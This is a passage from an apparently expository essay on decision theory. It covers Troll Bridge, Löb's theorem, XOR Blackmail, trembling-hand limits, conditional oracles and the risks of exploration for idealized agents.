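An agent that is 99% confident in its logic should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The Troll Bridge agent values it at −10 no matter how confident it is. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Using probabilities does avoid some other problems that Löb's theorem causes. Demski and colleagues mention that the theorem obstructed early work on agents that must prove their acts are good before trusting their successors, and that Stuart Armstrong noticed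 this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners.

Dropping the chicken rule would bring back a more common error. Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. If the agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", so it would take the $5. Löb's theorem can make this reasoning support itself, so that the agent does take the $5. The chicken rule prevents this by making the agent take the $10 if it proves that it won't.

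Experience doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent based on logical induction explores at random, and the troll treats exploration as another dumb reason to cross. According to *Troll Bridge*, the agent might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. It ends up refusing whatever its initial estimate of the value of crossing. A simple reward learner that doesn't reason logically crosses every day if its initial estimate is high enough, and the results confirm the estimate. If the estimate is low, it crosses only to explore, and the troll punishes it each time.

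### Counterfactuals that don't follow every proof

Demski's Dutch book seems to make the problem worse, because it requires counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones, and the conditional ones favor not crossing. An agent could avoid this by following logic loosely, so that it could find a proof without becoming certain of the conclusion. Demski finds this unprincipled because following logic more closely generally protects an agent from bookies, so the agent would have to reason carefully everywhere except at this bridge.

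*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* explains how an agent can cross if its counterfactual and conditional expectations match but it doesn't calculate one from the other. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and a proof of S wouldn't change them. If S were provable, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would be −10, but it would still cross because its counterfactual expectation for crossing would still be 10. It would be crossing because that looked best, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the agent would get 10.

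A proof of S would therefore no longer make S true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof of S, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The two expectations differ only in a case that never arises, so a bookie can't exploit the difference.

The troll might instead blow up the bridge whenever a difference between an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations leads the agent to cross. Demski answers that this troll would punish anyone who didn't decide as an evidential decision theorist does, and evidential decision theorists don't cross either. Nobody could cross safely, so refusing would no longer be a mistake.

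### A troll for any system

A commenter replied that the troll can target whatever system, X, produces the counterfactuals. The troll then blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. If X allows the same kinds of inference as arithmetic, including inferences about its own proofs, the argument for refusing to cross can be repeated inside X. To block it, X would have to lack some rule that arithmetic has, and the commenter couldn't see which ordinary rule would be invalid for counterfactuals. If there were one, the agent could drop it from all its reasoning and wouldn't need a separate system.

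Demski agreed that this was a serious concern. He wanted X to be very weak, so that a proof of "if I cross, the bridge blows up" wouldn't settle what would happen if the agent crossed. In logic, that conditional is true whenever the agent doesn't cross, and he suspected the mistake was treating it as a counterfactual. But he conceded that his proposal permits crossing but doesn't require it. If refusing to cross is irrational, he should be able to state a principle that rules it out, and he wrote, "I don't have any proposal for that." Even under his proposal, a market of beliefs could lead an agent to refuse if the wrong traders started with most of the money.

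He also hoped that learning would provide a safeguard. An agent that starts out believing that crossing is worth 10 will cross, and its experience will confirm the belief. The commenter replied with the example of an agent that believes crossing is worth −10 and never crosses. This agent is also right, because it would cross only if something had gone wrong with its reasoning, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. Since it never crosses, experience can't refute its belief.

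Demski thinks deliberate experiments will bring the two expectations together. They would help here only if the troll didn't count them as a dumb reason to cross, and only if the two expectations differed to begin with. The second agent's expectations may both be −10, in which case they already agree.

### A letter about termites

Causal and evidential agents can also disagree about acts they never take in cases without self-referential proofs. In XOR Blackmail, described in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if she has termites or would pay, but not both, a condition programmers call "XOR". The letter explains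 all this, and the predictor is never wrong. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense, because the predictor didn't put the termites there.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

Suppose she receives the letter. If she pays, she can conclude that she has no termites, so her expected payoff conditional on paying is −$1,000. If she refuses, she must have termites, so her expected payoff conditional on refusing is −$1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays. A causal decision theorist holds the state of the house fixed and refuses, because paying would cost another $1,000 whether or not she has termites.

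Refusing is the better policy. If the chance of termites is 1%, people who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, while people who would pay lose $10,990 because they also pay $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites.

But neither agent makes a mistake about the act it takes. Once each is certain of its choice, they have these expectations:

| | Act it takes | Act it doesn't take |
|---|---|---|
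| Causal agent | refuse: −$1,000,000 | pay: −$1,001,000 |
| Evidential agent | pay: −$1,000 | refuse: −$1,000,000 |

The results test only the expectations in the first column, and they confirm them every time. Only the evidential agent expects to avoid disaster, though Demski writes that both agents do. The causal agent can work out that it has termites, because an agent that is going to refuse receives the letter only if it has them.

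Learning from more letters could even favour the worse policy. Suppose a homeowner gets many such letters, sometimes pays and sometimes refuses, and the predictor foresees each choice. In her records, she loses $1,000 whenever she pays and $1,000,000 whenever she refuses. The records are accurate, but they leave out the times when no letter came, and a policy of refusing saves money only at those times.

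The tickle defence doesn't help the evidential decision theorist here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly, and that paying still looks best to her once she is sure she will do it. She avoids paying only if she assigns it probability zero, which leaves her expected utility conditional on paying undefined. They argue that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need someone else to work out the right act and convince the agent that she will take it.

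Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's complaint about ostriches, but they prefer a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds. Each flash is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure any later flash is also red. He then forgets the round, and he is certain he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

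If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red flash makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, the flash may be a second flash that he rigged or that followed a green one, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, though paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view about evidence and memory loss, as in Sleeping Beauty.

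### Acts and policies

Demski doesn't count XOR Blackmail as a counterexample to his view that the two expectations should agree. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor must work out what the homeowner would do if she received it, even if she never will. Demski describes this as running a copy of her with false inputs. In the original Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor can run an exact copy, because the agent sees the same closed box whatever the prediction. He concludes that the homeowner should either choose a policy for letters of this kind, as an updateless agent would, or doubt her senses, since she might be the copy.

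Demski relies on the same distinction between acts and policies when he defends evidential decision theory as consistent, so it is more than a convenient way to set aside an awkward case. The distinction doesn't simply favour causal decision theory, either. A causal decision theorist refuses to pay the letter writer, but also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where paying is the better policy.

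Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict on the letter with functional decision theory, under which the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer. The causal agent thinks that if it had paid, it would still have had the letter and the termites, so a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The functional agent thinks that if it were the kind of agent that pays, it wouldn't have received a letter when its house had termites. Both agents always refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid.

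### Trembling hands

One possible repair is to suppose that every agent has a small chance of taking any act by accident. We could then define its expectations about untaken acts as the values they approach as accidents become rarer. Game theorists use "trembling hands" in this way to exclude some unreasonable equilibria. Since every act would have a positive probability, Demski's arguments would apply to every act. But he noted that we would first need a reason to treat causal agents as limits of trembling ones.

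In XOR Blackmail, the effect of this repair depends on whether the predictor foresees the trembles. If it does, an accidental payment still means that there are no termites, and an evidential decision theorist still pays. If it foresees only what the homeowner intends, she settles on refusing. While she intends to pay, she gets the letter only if she has no termites, so refusing by accident costs her nothing, whereas paying costs her $1,000. Once she intends to refuse, she gets the letter only if she has termites, and paying by accident just adds $1,000 to her loss.

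Trembles can also make a bad choice look good. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it intended, and it must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent always intends to take the $1, it takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, for a net loss of $900. Its conditional expectation for taking the $100 is therefore −$900, so it keeps taking the $1. That expectation is accurate when a ray causes the choice, but if the agent took the $100 deliberately, it would owe nothing for a check-up and gain the full $100.

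Adding harmless trembles helps only if they are common enough. If they happen as often as the rays, taking the $100 is worth (100 − 900) / 2 = −$400 on average. If they happen ten times as often, it is worth (10 × 100 − 900) / 11 ≈ $9, and the agent switches to the $100. Making both kinds of accident rarer by the same factor doesn't change these averages, so the limit depends on the ratio between them.

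### Agents that explore less and less

Jessica Taylor found a way to use such limits without making the agent itself explore. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* relies on a hypothetical device called a conditional oracle. The agent can ask the oracle what a program would do given some condition, even if the program contains the agent and consults the same oracle. Taylor proved that an oracle exists that answers questions about itself accurately. An evidential decision theorist can then use its answers as conditional probabilities.

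We can think of Taylor's agent as learning from an endless series of agents that explore less and less. In the choice between $5 and $10, an agent that explores 1% of the time finds that taking the $10 pays $10, as does one that explores 0.1% of the time, and so on. The limit of these payoffs is also $10, so Taylor's agent takes the $10 without ever having to try the $5.

This gives every act an expectation, but not necessarily a sensible one. If the letter writer foresees each exploring agent's act, paying goes with a $1,000 loss at every stage, and the limiting agent pays. If the agents in the series cross the troll's bridge only when exploring, and the troll punishes them for it, the limiting expectation for crossing is −10. Demski also asks why a causal agent's counterfactual expectations should equal these limits. The Dutch book doesn't establish this, because the limiting agent may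 give the act probability zero.

### The scary door

Forcing an agent to test everything can be unreasonable. In Demski's example, red doors may hide monsters that would destroy the universe. The agent can't find out without opening a door, and if the doors are safe, it would sometimes have good reasons to go through them.

An agent that opens each red door with probability 0.001 to learn what happens has about a 63% chance of opening at least one of the first thousand. If there are monsters, opening one destroys the universe. An agent that leaves every door shut avoids this risk, but it may never learn to act well if the doors are safe. No learning rule removes this conflict between guaranteeing that the agent learns the truth and acting sensibly on its present beliefs.

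Taylor's proposal at least distinguishes the doors from the choice between $5 and $10. An agent can work out without experimenting that taking $10 leaves it with $10, but it can't work out what is behind a door by reasoning alone. Imagining agents that open the doors less and less often doesn't help, because the imagined results depend on what the agent already believes about the monsters.

If an agent keeps the doors shut, its counterfactual and conditional expectations about opening them may therefore differ permanently. It has no observations to support either, and it would be foolish to open a door just to make the two expectations agree.
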